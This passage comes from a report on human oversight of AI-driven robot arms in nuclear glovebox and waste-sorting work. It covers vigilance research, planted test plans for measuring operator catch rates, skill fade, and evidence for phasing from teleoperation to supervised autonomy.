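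Rare problems are easy to miss. In a visual-search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in their version of the task when people could correct a hasty answer. A waste-sorting screen could likewise give the operator a few seconds to withdraw an approval before the arm moves.

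Attention also fades with time. Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble radar watching, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. A glovebox camera view is busier and operators know the work, so none of these figures can serve as an error rate for a nuclear site. But they suggest that a reliable robot may be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because the operator rarely sees it fail.

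Adelard lists several other reasons for trusting AI too much. Users may doubt their own ability to do a complex task, or assume that software which did well on easy cases will do well on hard ones. They may also keep trusting a system after drift has made it worse. Users can also trust software too little, and may ignore it when it is right because they saw it fail early on an item they consider easy.

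Showing the software's uncertainty may help people decide where to look, if the uncertainty estimate is well calibrated. Adelard thinks a written explanation is useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current "explainable AI" methods do not meet this standard. A picture of the planned path beside the measured obstacles may be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software chose that path.

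A site could measure how well its operators check the software by mixing known bad plans into the approval queue. A separate lock would stop the arm from carrying out any that they approved. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If operators reject 54 of 60 bad plans, their measured catch rate is 90%. At that rate, 100 real errors would lead to about ten wrong approvals. If the rate fell to 59%, there would be about 41.

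The operator could record their own label for the waste before seeing the software's. This keeps the two opinions more independent but takes longer. Sites may resist it because, as Adelard notes, they may adopt AI to work faster or to employ less skilled, cheaper operators. These changes could remove the time and knowledge that the checks depend on.

### Where the two British sandboxes agree

The glovebox group in the 2023 sandbox thought that people should be needed during operation only if the AI fails. The system would already be in a safe state, with the fault clearly shown, and people would choose between reassessment, recovery and maintenance. ONR and the Environment Agency add that people would still be needed to design, configure and install the system.

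ONR's 2026 report calls for building human involvement into the design, with clear roles and limits on the decisions that people and AI can make. Users should be able to see what the AI is doing, how uncertain it is and when they need to intervene. The report also names fatigue, lapses of attention and urgent handovers as problems to manage.

The difference partly reflects the systems they considered. The 2023 group discussed arms that could hit a wall within a second, while the 2026 examples used AI to interpret images, where a person usually has time to check. The two approaches can also be combined, since calling someone only after an automatic stop is itself a designed human role and avoids the 1.5-second problem.

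Both reports say that operators should understand the system's limits, and treat the loss of human skills as a risk. The 2023 report says licensees should include this risk in the hazard analysis. The 2026 report emphasizes cases where people make the final decision or must step in when the AI is unavailable.

The 2023 glovebox design could make that problem worse. If the robot needs human recovery once a month and 12 operators share the work, each handles about one real fault a year. That fault may also be the hardest job in the plant, perhaps with a jammed arm, a broken camera and a leaking can in the gripper. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine practice people need for the rare occasions when they must take over. Regular teleoperation in a replica glovebox would preserve some of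 the operators' skill, especially if instructors disabled a camera or trapped the arm.

The other group in the 2023 sandbox, which studied structural inspection, wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI, but recognised that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. Having to do so could discourage an operator who has a sound suspicion but no proof. A site using a robot arm could let anyone stop the work without giving a reason, then require an explanation before work restarts.

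### Moving from teleoperation to supervised autonomy

Both reports favour introducing AI in phases. In one possible sequence, outlined in workshop notes from 2023, the AI first learns from the operator, then works under the operator's supervision, and finally works autonomously within limits set by other technology. ONR and the Environment Agency recommend a separate hazard analysis for each way of using the system. Their presumption against relying on old training data also applies to each new phase.

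Neither report sets a pass mark for moving from one phase to the next. For a glovebox arm, the evidence might look like this:

| Step | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| From teleoperation to advice | The software makes suggestions that operators cannot see, and engineers compare them with measured labels and the operators' actions |
| From advice to movement after approval | Dangerous proposals are rare before anyone corrects them, and operators reject most of the bad plans planted in the queue |
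| From approval to supervised autonomy | The arm works in a replica without human corrections, physical limits and automatic stops contain its worst errors, and operators can recover it from faults |

A good record under close supervision can make the software look much safer than it is. Suppose it proposes 10,000 movements, of which 100 are dangerous, and operators reject 98 of the dangerous ones. The robot then makes two dangerous movements, or one for every 5,000 proposed. If the site stops requiring approval and nothing else catches the errors, the robot makes all 100, which is 50 times as many. The site therefore needs to count rejected proposals as well as accidents.

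Even a complete count of operator interventions may not predict how the controller will perform in the next phase. An operator who corrects each small error keeps the arm in familiar positions, so the controller rarely has to recover from its own mistakes. Operators may also do the awkward jobs themselves and leave the easy ones to the controller. Trials for the next phase should include those awkward jobs and let errors develop without correction, which a team can do safely with harmless objects in a replica of the work area.

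A supervisor who approves every grasp has to look at each one. Once the robot no longer needs that approval, the same person may watch for hours without doing anything, and the site may then save money by assigning them four robots instead of one. Records from operators who each watched one robot would be weak evidence of how quickly someone watching four would notice a fault.

Permission to reduce supervision should also include conditions for restoring it. After a new camera is installed, an unfamiliar type of waste appears or more plans are rejected, operators could go back to approving every movement until engineers have investigated. The site can do this only if it has kept the hand controls working and enough operators in practice.
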